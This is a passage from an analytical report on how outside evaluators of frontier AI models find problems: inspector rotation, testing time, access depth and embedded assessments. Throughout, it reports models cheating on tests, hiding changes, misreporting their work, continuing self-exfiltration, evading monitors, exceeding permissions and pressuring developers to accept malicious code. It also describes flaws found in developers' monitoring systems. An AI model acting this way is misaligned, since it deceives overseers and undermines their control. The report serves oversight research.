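Inspectors typically spent four days at a firm with fewer than 100 such clients and five months at a larger one. Earlier research had found that larger firms do better audits, so ranking firms by the number of weaknesses inspectors found would have put many of them in the wrong order. Ranking AI developers by the number of problems found would have the same fault if a government evaluator spent months on one company's models and days on another's.

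There is some evidence that peer reviews and PCAOB inspections identified the same firms as weak. The PCAOB appears to have used the old peer reviews to decide which firms to inspect first. Among firms with an earlier peer review, 12.2% of those it inspected in 2004 had received one of the two worst grades, compared with 2.9% in 2005 and none in 2006 or 2007. Firms with worse peer reviews also tended to have more weaknesses in their PCAOB reports.

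*PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* judged auditors by measures such as how likely their clients were to have to correct their accounts. It found that PCAOB reports could be used to tell good auditors from poor ones, but found no evidence that peer reviews could. This conflicts with Hilary and Lennox's result on SEC cases, perhaps because the two studies measured quality differently. Löhlein concluded that both kinds of outside review tend to go with better audits, but that research had not settled which works better.

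Löhlein lists several scholars who see the change from peer review to PCAOB inspection as a trade of expertise for independence, including DeFond, who commented on Lennox and Pittman's study in *How should the auditors be audited?* (2010). Peer reviewers were practising auditors, while PCAOB inspectors had left their firms, though they had an average of 12 years' experience. Löhlein describes cases in which inspectors overlooked or misjudged the riskiest part of an audit because they lacked experience in the field. UK AISI's success against OpenAI's safeguards suggests that the loss of expertise may be smaller in AI.

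A public inspector may also face political pressure. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by the former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer, examines a sudden improvement at the four largest audit firms. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 20% of the audits it inspected in 2024, but only 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years.

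Kramer doubts the firms improved so quickly. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and he suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings the staff had proposed. He admits this is speculation, because the process is confidential. If CAISI began to report fewer problems, outsiders would have the same difficulty telling whether the models had improved or CAISI had become more lenient.

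### Inspectors who come back

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 inspections of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out the inspections between 2004 and 2009, mostly for brands that bought the factories' goods. The researchers compared inspections of the same factory over time, so permanent differences between factories, such as one being more dangerous than another, can't explain the results.

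When an audit team included someone who had inspected the factory before, it recorded 4% fewer violations. The average inspection recorded 6.5 violations, so this is about one fewer in every three or four inspections. The company assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably didn't send familiar auditors to factories it expected to have fewer violations.

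The number of recorded violations also fell with each inspection, whoever carried it out. Auditors recorded about 0.9 fewer violations at a factory's second inspection than at its first, and 2.8 fewer at its fourth. Factories may have fixed the problems or learned to hide them. The researchers adjusted for this decline before estimating the effect of a returning auditor. But they had no independent record of conditions in each factory, so they could not tell whether returning auditors overlooked violations, chose not to report them or looked for the same things as last time.

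*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) used a better measure of what inspectors at medical device plants had missed, the number of products later recalled. Today's Medical Developments quotes Ball explaining that recalls are hard to manipulate, whereas a fall in violations may mean that a plant has improved. The data covered seven years, 4,767 inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and 2,863 recalls.

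*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* found that the risk of a recall was 21% higher after an inspector's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. Inspection results also predicted future recalls less reliably as the inspector got to know the plant. The paper's online appendix lists only 171 third visits, so the 57% figure is less certain than the 21%.

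Familiar inspectors were about as likely as new ones to give the worst of the FDA's three grades, which means the plant must make improvements, according to Gies Business (2025). Someone who counted only the worst grades would therefore have seen no change. Siemsen suggested that plants relax their standards once managers know the inspector. If developers do the same, more problems could follow a familiar evaluator's review even when it is as careful as a new evaluator's.

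The FDA did not assign inspectors at random, so it might have sent the same people back to troublesome plants. In the appendix, a plant's previous grade did not predict whether an inspector would return, which is somewhat reassuring. But plants whose devices needed the strictest form of approval had more repeat visits by the same inspector. The researchers adjusted for this and for a plant's earlier recalls, but they could not adjust for what only the FDA's managers knew.

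INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) reports researchers' estimate that rotating inspectors could prevent about 100 recalls a year (20%) for $800,000 in extra travel, or about $8,000 per recall prevented. However, the estimate is a projection from past records, and the FDA had not tested it by changing its schedule.

### Fresh eyes and accumulated knowledge

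A new reviewer has no old habits or friendships but has to learn how the place works. The FDA data suggest that bringing an inspector back after a colleague's visit can provide some of the benefits of both a fresh view and familiarity with the plant. Of 1,570 repeat visits, 1,147 came directly after the same inspector's last visit, and 423 came after someone else had inspected the plant in between. In one version of the analysis, each additional back-to-back visit was associated with a recall risk about 22% higher, and each return after a colleague's visit with a risk about 40% lower.

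The second estimate is based on fewer inspections and may not be causal. But it fits the idea that an inspector's knowledge stays useful even after someone else has done an inspection in between. In AI, METR could review one model, Apollo Research the next, and METR the one after that, so both would get to know the developer without reviewing two models in a row.

A reviewer's skill can matter as much as whether the reviewer is new. In the factory study, audit teams recorded 0.14 more violations for each additional training course their best-trained member had taken, so two courses roughly offset the effect of a returning auditor. Teams with more experience also recorded more violations, though each additional year added less. Replacing a well-trained reviewer with a poorly trained one could leave more problems undiscovered.

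Changing reviewers also slows the work. Managers at several auditing companies told Short and colleagues that returning auditors could finish faster because they knew the factory and its staff. A factory inspector who spends half a day learning the layout can stay a little longer, but an AI evaluator with four or five business days before a release may spend much of that time learning unfamiliar tools.

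In both studies, the new inspector came from the same organisation as the old one. An FDA inspector can read a colleague's report and use the same manual. If Google took over from OpenAI as the reviewer of Anthropic's models, it would start without OpenAI's tools or notes unless the scheme required OpenAI to hand them over. Rotating staff within UK AISI would be closer to the rotation in these studies than rotating the job among competing labs.

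California makes companies that report greenhouse gas emissions change their verification firm every six years, according to Short and colleagues. Several countries have similar rules for financial auditors, but Oxford Law Blogs (2019) argues that compulsory rotation looks counterproductive because the main threat to an auditor's independence is that company managers want a compliant auditor. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but rotation does have a weakness if managers choose the replacement, because each change gives them another chance to find someone lenient. Choosing the replacement by lot would prevent this.

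### Who pays the reviewer

The factory auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the inspection than when the buyer did, which is twice the effect of a returning auditor. Buyers nearly always decided who paid, and the auditing company's staff said this did not depend on how well a factory had performed. But the choice of who paid was not random, so factories that paid may have differed from the others in ways missing from the data.

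Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a randomised trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Short and colleagues cite it among the evidence that auditors are more lax with clients who pay them. A randomised trial is stronger evidence than an analysis of old records, because chance decides who comes under the new rules. But this trial changed several things at once. Auditors in the new system were paid from a central fund, did not choose their plants and knew someone might recheck their readings. The trial supports the whole package more than any one part.

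Much of that package could work for AI. Developers could pay into a common fund that would assign evaluators and pay them a fixed fee. A second evaluator could repeat some of the tests, much as an inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney again. Rechecking is easiest when the first evaluator has reported a jailbreak, because the second can try it. If the first evaluator reports nothing, the second has to search from the beginning and may miss a problem.

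### Written standards

All these inspectors had written rules to apply. The factory auditors marked each item on a common list as a violation or not, and the researchers kept only the items that auditors in every country interpreted the same way. A blocked fire exit, for example, is a violation no matter who finds it. Accountants had professional auditing standards, and the FDA's inspectors cited numbered regulations.

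Jailbreak testing is the part of AI review that comes closest to this, because a developer's policy usually states which requests the model must refuse. Other problems have no agreed standard, such as how much flattery is too much or when a model should stop going along with a user's delusion, so two reviewers could read the same conversation and disagree about whether it contains a fault.

Rotation could be more valuable in AI than the 4% from the factory study suggests. A new factory auditor works through the same list as the old one, while a new AI evaluator may bring tests that nobody has tried on the model, as Anthropic did with its unusual scenarios in 2025. But the new evaluator may also have a different idea of what counts as a problem.

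## How the length and depth of access affect what is found

What outside evaluators find depends partly on how long they have to test and partly on the depth of their access, meaning how much they can see of the model and the company that developed it. Even an evaluator with unusual tests will find nothing new if the developer releases the model before those tests are ready.

### How long evaluators get

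Developers publish the length of outside tests for only some of their models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the known figures. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 gathered the figures from system cards and evaluators' reports, and miclchen checked only some of them, so some could be wrong. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* also gives three weeks for o3, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also gives less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 comes directly from METR (2026).

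| Model and release | Reviewer | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
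| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Astra, 2026 | SecureBio | 4 working days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. None of the tests in the table lasted that long. The GPT-5 test came closest. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10 and OpenAI released the model 20 business days later, on August 7, but METR had to deliver preliminary results by August 1.

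Some testers told Axios in summer 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). METR's access windows have shortened since GPT-5, though they are still longer than the week it had for GPT-4.5. The table can't show whether this is a general trend, because it compares different evaluators and leaves out tests whose length nobody published.

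Evaluators also do less testing during an access period than its length suggests. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days" of attacks on the model. According to Axios, researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach the usage limit. An evaluator with ten days and a low limit may run fewer tests than one with three days and no limit.

### What a short window rules out

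An evaluator first has to get the model working in its own testing software. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI gave it a set-up guide for GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably saved some time. The evaluator then runs the tests it already has and reads the results. These steps fit into a week, but they mostly find the kinds of problems the evaluator has seen in earlier models.

Measuring how often a failure occurs takes longer than seeing it once. If a model does something alarming in one of 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18. Narrowing that range takes hundreds or thousands more runs, and on some tasks each run takes hours. Reruns can also show that evaluators overestimated a danger. As Charnock and colleagues point out, more time reduces false alarms as well as missed problems.

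Sometimes the first results show that the evaluator needs a new test. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test software or taking forbidden shortcuts, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

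| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. A better figure would probably require writing tasks on which the model could not cheat, timing people on them, and testing the model again. METR's conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research relied partly on other test results that OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. An outside evaluator without the time or means to build a new test may end up relying on the developer's own evidence.

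A developer that finishes a model a week before launch can't give evaluators 20 days with the final version unless it delays the launch. METR tested only an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. For o3, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Providing both is probably the best compromise, since evaluators can build their tests on the early version and repeat the important ones on the final version.

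The developer also needs time to act on the results. METR and SecureBio each had about a week with an OpenAI model, but METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its release in September 2024, while SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before its release.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people or secretly work against them. Anthropic gave it one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26, then released the model on February 5. Apollo therefore had at most eight working days with the second checkpoint before release, and it has indicated that its testing window was shorter than the dates suggest.

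According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what it would do when it believed the situation was real. To learn more, Apollo would have needed to develop new experiments, perhaps with scenarios closer to ordinary work. It expected this to take significant time and decided not to give a formal assessment.

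Apollo therefore added nothing to the count of problems found before the release, just as if it had tested the model thoroughly and found none. Another evaluator might have run its standard tests, seen good behaviour and reported a clean result. That report would have been less useful than Apollo's refusal, even though it would have looked more useful.

Outside testers had only days with the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi writes that this was not enough, though he thinks proper testing would probably have supported the release. Twenty business days might not have been enough either, because the model could have recognised the new experiments as tests too, but Apollo would at least have had the chance to try them.

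Some of the closer outside scrutiny of Claude Opus 4.6 came after its release. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) published its review of the report on March 12, five weeks after the model was released.

### What deeper access adds

Charnock and colleagues describe three kinds of access to a model. An evaluator with black-box access sends requests and reads the model's answers and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access lets the evaluator examine all of the model's internal calculations and retrain it.

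Internal data can save a lot of testing. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A black-box evaluator who asks 500 times has only a 39% chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. An evaluator who can see the model's output probabilities can calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear. Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period if the evaluator already knows which answer to look for.

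*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues, reports the most direct experiment on depth of access. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it predicted the automated graders used in training would score highly, even when users would not want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had the model's weights (the numerical settings that make up the model) and its training data. All three found the objective, using methods that included studying the model's internals, testing its behaviour and searching the training data. The fourth team could only send the model requests through an API and did not find the objective.

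Four teams are too few to prove much. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result does not show how much each helped. The researchers had also planted a hidden objective for the teams to find, whereas an evaluator of a commercial model doesn't know whether there is one.

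Charnock and colleagues also cite Che and colleagues (2025) as evidence that internal access makes attacks on a model more effective. Che and colleagues attacked models whose harmful knowledge had supposedly been removed, using five techniques that changed only the model's input and six that changed its internal state or weights. As few as 16 steps of further training could restore the knowledge. The success of the internal attacks also gave a cautious estimate of how well input attacks that the researchers had held back would work.

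This second result matters more for pre-release testing. Customers of a closed model can't retrain it, so a weakness that appears only after retraining may pose little danger unless someone steals the weights. But if internal attacks also predict how well ordinary attacks will work, an evaluator can use them to estimate the danger from jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. This relationship is less certain for the largest commercial models with several layers of safeguards.

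Some developers already take the more modest step of giving evaluators access to a model's private reasoning. UK AISI needed this access to see that GPT-5.6 Sol was knowingly concealing sabotage from the user. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that several organisations could read GPT-5's reasoning, partly so they could notice if the model was hiding its abilities.

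Outsiders can also find faults in the developer's tests rather than in the model. Before releasing the open model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous someone with bad intentions could make it. Few outside groups have the computing power to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked evaluators to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final experiment based on their recommendations. A count of flaws in gpt-oss would not include these changes, although they may have given OpenAI a more accurate idea of the danger.

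As with rival review, the main argument against deeper access is that secrets may leak. METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes no sensitive information was lost. A similar theft from an evaluator with access to an unreleased model could be much more serious.

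### What independent evaluators have reported

Independent evaluators' pre-release reports include both faults and measurements of ability. During three weeks of access to o3, METR found that the model tried to cheat on METR's tests in about 1–2% of cases. In a timed exercise, o3 interfered with the clock so that its program seemed much faster than it was. Apollo, testing the same model for OpenAI, found more deliberate dishonesty. In one scenario, o3 agreed not to use a certain tool, used it anyway and invented another explanation for its success. In another, it raised its own computing limit from 100 units to 500 and concealed the change.

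A year later, METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It also reported that the model concealed misbehaviour, but part of its evidence came from incidents that OpenAI had already found and shared. In one, the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR's own examples of cheating were probably new to OpenAI, but OpenAI already knew about the general problem.

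METR found this somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch the model in obvious misbehaviour, it would probably notice worse behaviour too. But METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, an ordinary test before release cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

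Some outside evaluations measure a model's abilities or effects rather than look for faults, so the number of faults they report doesn't indicate whether the evaluator had enough time. METR had ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to judge whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's own research. It did not try to assess the model's alignment, and it produced no list of faults. SecureBio likewise spent its eight days with GPT-5.5 measuring the model's abilities in biology.

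METR soon studied research speed again, with much deeper access. In November 2026, after several months of investigation inside Anthropic, it estimated that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the Opus 5.5 system card had given an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

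The two estimates are closer than they seem. METR's range in November was about 1.3 to 3 times, and "at least 1.5" does not exclude 2. The later estimate also drew on newer internal models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 had denied only that AI was responsible for a sustained doubling of the company's pace, whereas METR attributed most, but not necessarily all, of the acceleration to AI. Still, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had probably passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, the deeper investigation led to a conclusion that the ten-day test had not.

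### Whether better access led to more findings

In these examples, deeper access has tended to go with more surprising findings, but the pattern for longer access is weaker. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 in six hours, while Apollo couldn't give a useful verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 in the days it had. A skilled tester can find a weakness quickly with a method that already works, but it takes longer to work out whether a model behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being watched. Extra time also helps less if the evaluator spends it repeating the same search, as the AI models in *HoF-Bench* did.

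The pattern can't show that better access caused the findings. Developers may give evaluators more time with a model they already suspect of being dangerous, which probably has more problems to find. An evaluator that sees something alarming in the first few days may ask for an extension, in which case the finding led to the longer access. Developers also tend to give the deepest access to evaluators they know well, who have had more practice on the company's models.

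The evaluators also looked for different things. METR studied research ability in Claude Opus 5.5 and cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, while Apollo looked for deception in o3. More capable models can misbehave in more ways, and the public sees only the results that developers allow evaluators to publish. There are too few cases to separate these influences statistically.

A developer could test the effect of time directly by giving several teams the same checkpoint and randomly assigning each team either one week or four. If all the teams reported their findings in the same way, the developer could see how many problems appeared only in the longer tests. It could use the same method to test the effect of deeper access. The planted-objective experiment shows that such comparisons are possible, though measuring the effect with any precision would take many more than four teams.

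### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this lets outsiders examine things they can't reach through an API, such as how well the company monitors the AI agents it uses for its own research. Embedding may also be safer than giving evaluators sensitive access over the internet, because the developer can require them to use its computers and leave all their material on site.

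METR carried out the first such assessment, at Anthropic in March 2026. David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors and restricts Anthropic's internal agents. METR (2026) reported that he found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since patched some of them, and none severely undermined the main claims in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

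One of the flaws caused the system to misclassify the agents' activity, which made it much less likely that anyone would monitor it. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is the clearest published example of a finding that depended on depth of access, because an evaluator could have tested Claude through the API for a year without discovering a fault in the monitoring software.

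METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from July 21 to August 11. The two researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that they found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. Another could have let OpenAI's coding agents get around security restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using them.

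The researchers also estimated that only 75–94% of the activity of OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI was still expanding the system during the exercise, so its staff might have closed some gaps anyway. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face break-in together, but there they were responding to an incident rather than looking for weaknesses beforehand.

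These vulnerabilities are hard to count as problems found before release because they were in the companies' own monitoring systems, not in a model awaiting release. They could have caused harm whether or not a release followed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad intentions could do damage during training or internal testing. On that view, an evaluator who arrives two weeks before launch may be too late to prevent such damage.

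METR has also tried a broader form of early assessment. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The assessment covered the four weeks from February 16 to March 16 and did not have to finish before a particular launch.

On October 15, Anthropic announced a larger arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, for instance, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's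 August risk report.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with four embedded assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes details from the companies, whose tasks differ considerably. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

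METR's task at OpenAI is the most relevant to whether outside evaluators find additional problems. METR will examine the company's largest round of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive, and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. If METR reports how many such cases it finds and how many OpenAI had already noticed, this will give a nearly direct count of what METR added. The count will cover only one training run, although METR had proposed a wider survey.

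Several researchers think the OpenAI programme falls well short of the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone the company has not approved in advance. None of the assessors can read the staff's internal Slack messages.

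These limits could reduce the number of problems the assessors find. Von Arx pointed out that employees can tell an outsider what the outsider has missed. An engineer's complaint on Slack that a monitor keeps failing might save an evaluator a week of searching. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that there are no established standards for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

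If Apollo's four months began when OpenAI announced the programme, they will end around March 2027. OpenAI may well release new models before it has Apollo's full results. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with public reports at least every three months, partly because a developer's models and internal systems change quickly.

Continuous assessment would need many more evaluators than there are now. Few organisations are qualified to do it, and Charnock and colleagues expect that some may have to move staff off pre-release testing. The six METR employees at Anthropic cannot spend the same weeks testing a Google model, so deeper access at one company could mean fewer findings at another.

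## What was done with the findings, and what surfaced later

Developers have responded to safety problems in at least four ways, but outside evaluators did not always find the problem.

| What the developer did | Problem | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Largely fixed it before release | An early Claude Opus 4 readily followed harmful instructions (2025) | Anthropic and Apollo Research |
| Fixed it, apparently after release | ChatGPT Agent had two security flaws (2025) | CAISI |
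| Cancelled the release | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions and misreported its work (2026) | OpenAI |
| Disclosed it but left most of it unfixed | Claude Opus 4 would continue an escape attempt that it believed had begun (2025) | Anthropic |

A developer can also do nothing about a finding, but outsiders would rarely hear about it. If the system card omits the problem, the public depends on the evaluator to disclose it, and the evaluator's contract may require the developer's consent to publish. A lack of public examples is therefore weak evidence that developers act on everything evaluators tell them.

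### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early checkpoint for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the checkpoint engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests, the model tried to write self-spreading malware, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model could not cause a catastrophe this way. It still advised Anthropic not to deploy the checkpoint, even inside the company.

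Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen. It attributed most of the behaviour to the checkpoint being far too willing to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text a business customer writes to tell the model how to behave. Anthropic had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. It restored the dataset, made several other rounds of changes and judged the problem largely solved.

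Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It concluded from similar scenarios of its own that the released version behaved roughly like other models on the market. That conclusion may well be right, but repeating Apollo's tests would have been a stronger check, since Apollo had already built them and had no stake in the launch.

Apollo's tests also had limits. Most told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none gave it the kind of instructions an ordinary assistant would receive. Some included obviously invented names, such as "SocialMedia Co.". Anthropic still called the increase in bad behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

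By Anthropic's account, Apollo added few or no findings beyond what the company already knew. Apollo's blunt advice may have made the repair more urgent, but Anthropic did not credit Apollo with any particular change. The case is better evidence that an outsider can independently confirm a serious problem in time for the developer to fix it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work to users.

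NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported an improvement in the new model, which had become less likely to give up when a task was hard. A model that tries harder may also be more inclined to ignore a restriction, though OpenAI did not say that one had caused the other. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which Jain apparently did not name.

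All three reports attribute the decision to OpenAI's internal testing, and none mentions an outside evaluator. OpenAI's tests had also slowed the release of its previous model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

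These cases show that a developer's own tests can change a release, even at considerable commercial cost. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference. The public record contains no equally clear example of an outside evaluator stopping a release. When UK AISI broke the safeguards of GPT-5.5 in April, OpenAI changed them and released the model before the institute could confirm that the changes worked. Developers see problems earlier and have the authority to act on them, so this difference does not show that outsiders' findings matter less.

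Timing also explains some of the difference from Claude Opus 4. Apollo had tested an early checkpoint of that model, so Anthropic could follow Apollo's advice by continuing to train it. GPT-6.1 Astra was days or weeks from its planned launch. OpenAI skipped that version and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### Releasing a model with a known problem

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in fictional scenarios where the model had already begun to copy itself out of the company's control, and the model generally continued. Anthropic found that its ordinary training did little to discourage this behaviour. It added targeted training only very late, so most of the problem remained in the released model.

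Anthropic gave two reasons for going ahead. It believed its security would stop a model this capable from escaping, and its tests showed that the model generally avoided starting escape attempts. Both reasons are reasonable, but they make the decision depend on the company's security, which Apollo did not examine when it tested the model.

eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had become better at controlling what appeared in its private reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors in adversarial tests. It was also more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, so it may misbehave less often but be harder to catch when it does.

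OpenAI disclosed the weakness and released the model anyway. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described the result as a race between models becoming safer and models becoming harder to monitor. The weakness could also reduce the number of problems found later, because a reviewer who relies on the model's reasoning would miss more of its misbehaviour.

### What surfaced after outside testing

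Four releases from 2025 and 2026 show different reasons why serious problems can surface after outsiders have tested a model or a closely related one. These examples cannot show how often reviewers miss problems.

The system card for Claude Opus 4 reported no serious sycophancy. But in Anthropic's exercise with OpenAI that summer, the model was one of the two that most often ended up encouraging a simulated user's delusions. Apollo had access to the model before release, but Anthropic had hired it to look for sabotage and deception. The later tests needed only ordinary access. Apollo might have caught the problem if it had been given a different assignment, although Anthropic's own sycophancy tests had missed it.

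GPT-5.6 Sol had unusually thorough outside testing before its general release on July 9, 2026. Later that month, UK AISI gave it and six other models hacking challenges on simulated networks, with real internet access and the companies' filters switched off. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, registering accounts with several outside providers and connecting attack tools to the public internet.

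Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was already available to a restricted group of customers, took the other 17. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 mistook two unconnected software developers for targets and pressed one to accept malicious code. The developer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

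An evaluator can see this behaviour only if the model can affect something outside the test or believes it can. UK AISI explained in October that it had since tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its tests. These precautions are sensible, but they could make real boundary-crossing harder to observe, so a later fall in such incidents would not by itself show that models had improved.

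Lack of time may be why GPT-6 Astra's attacks on simulated software projects became public only after its release. UK AISI had access to the model and clearly had the remit and skill to test it. If it ran those simulations after the release, the most likely reason is that its pause in risky hacking tests had left it without a secure place to run them earlier.

UK AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. Within days of the release, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, described a problem in Claude Fable 5.2, the sister model of Mythos 5.2. Fable 5.2 had almost stopped taking the obvious shortcuts in tests designed to tempt it, but in some runs it claimed that its solution used slightly different numbers from those in its code. At first peralice thought the automatic graders had made a mistake.

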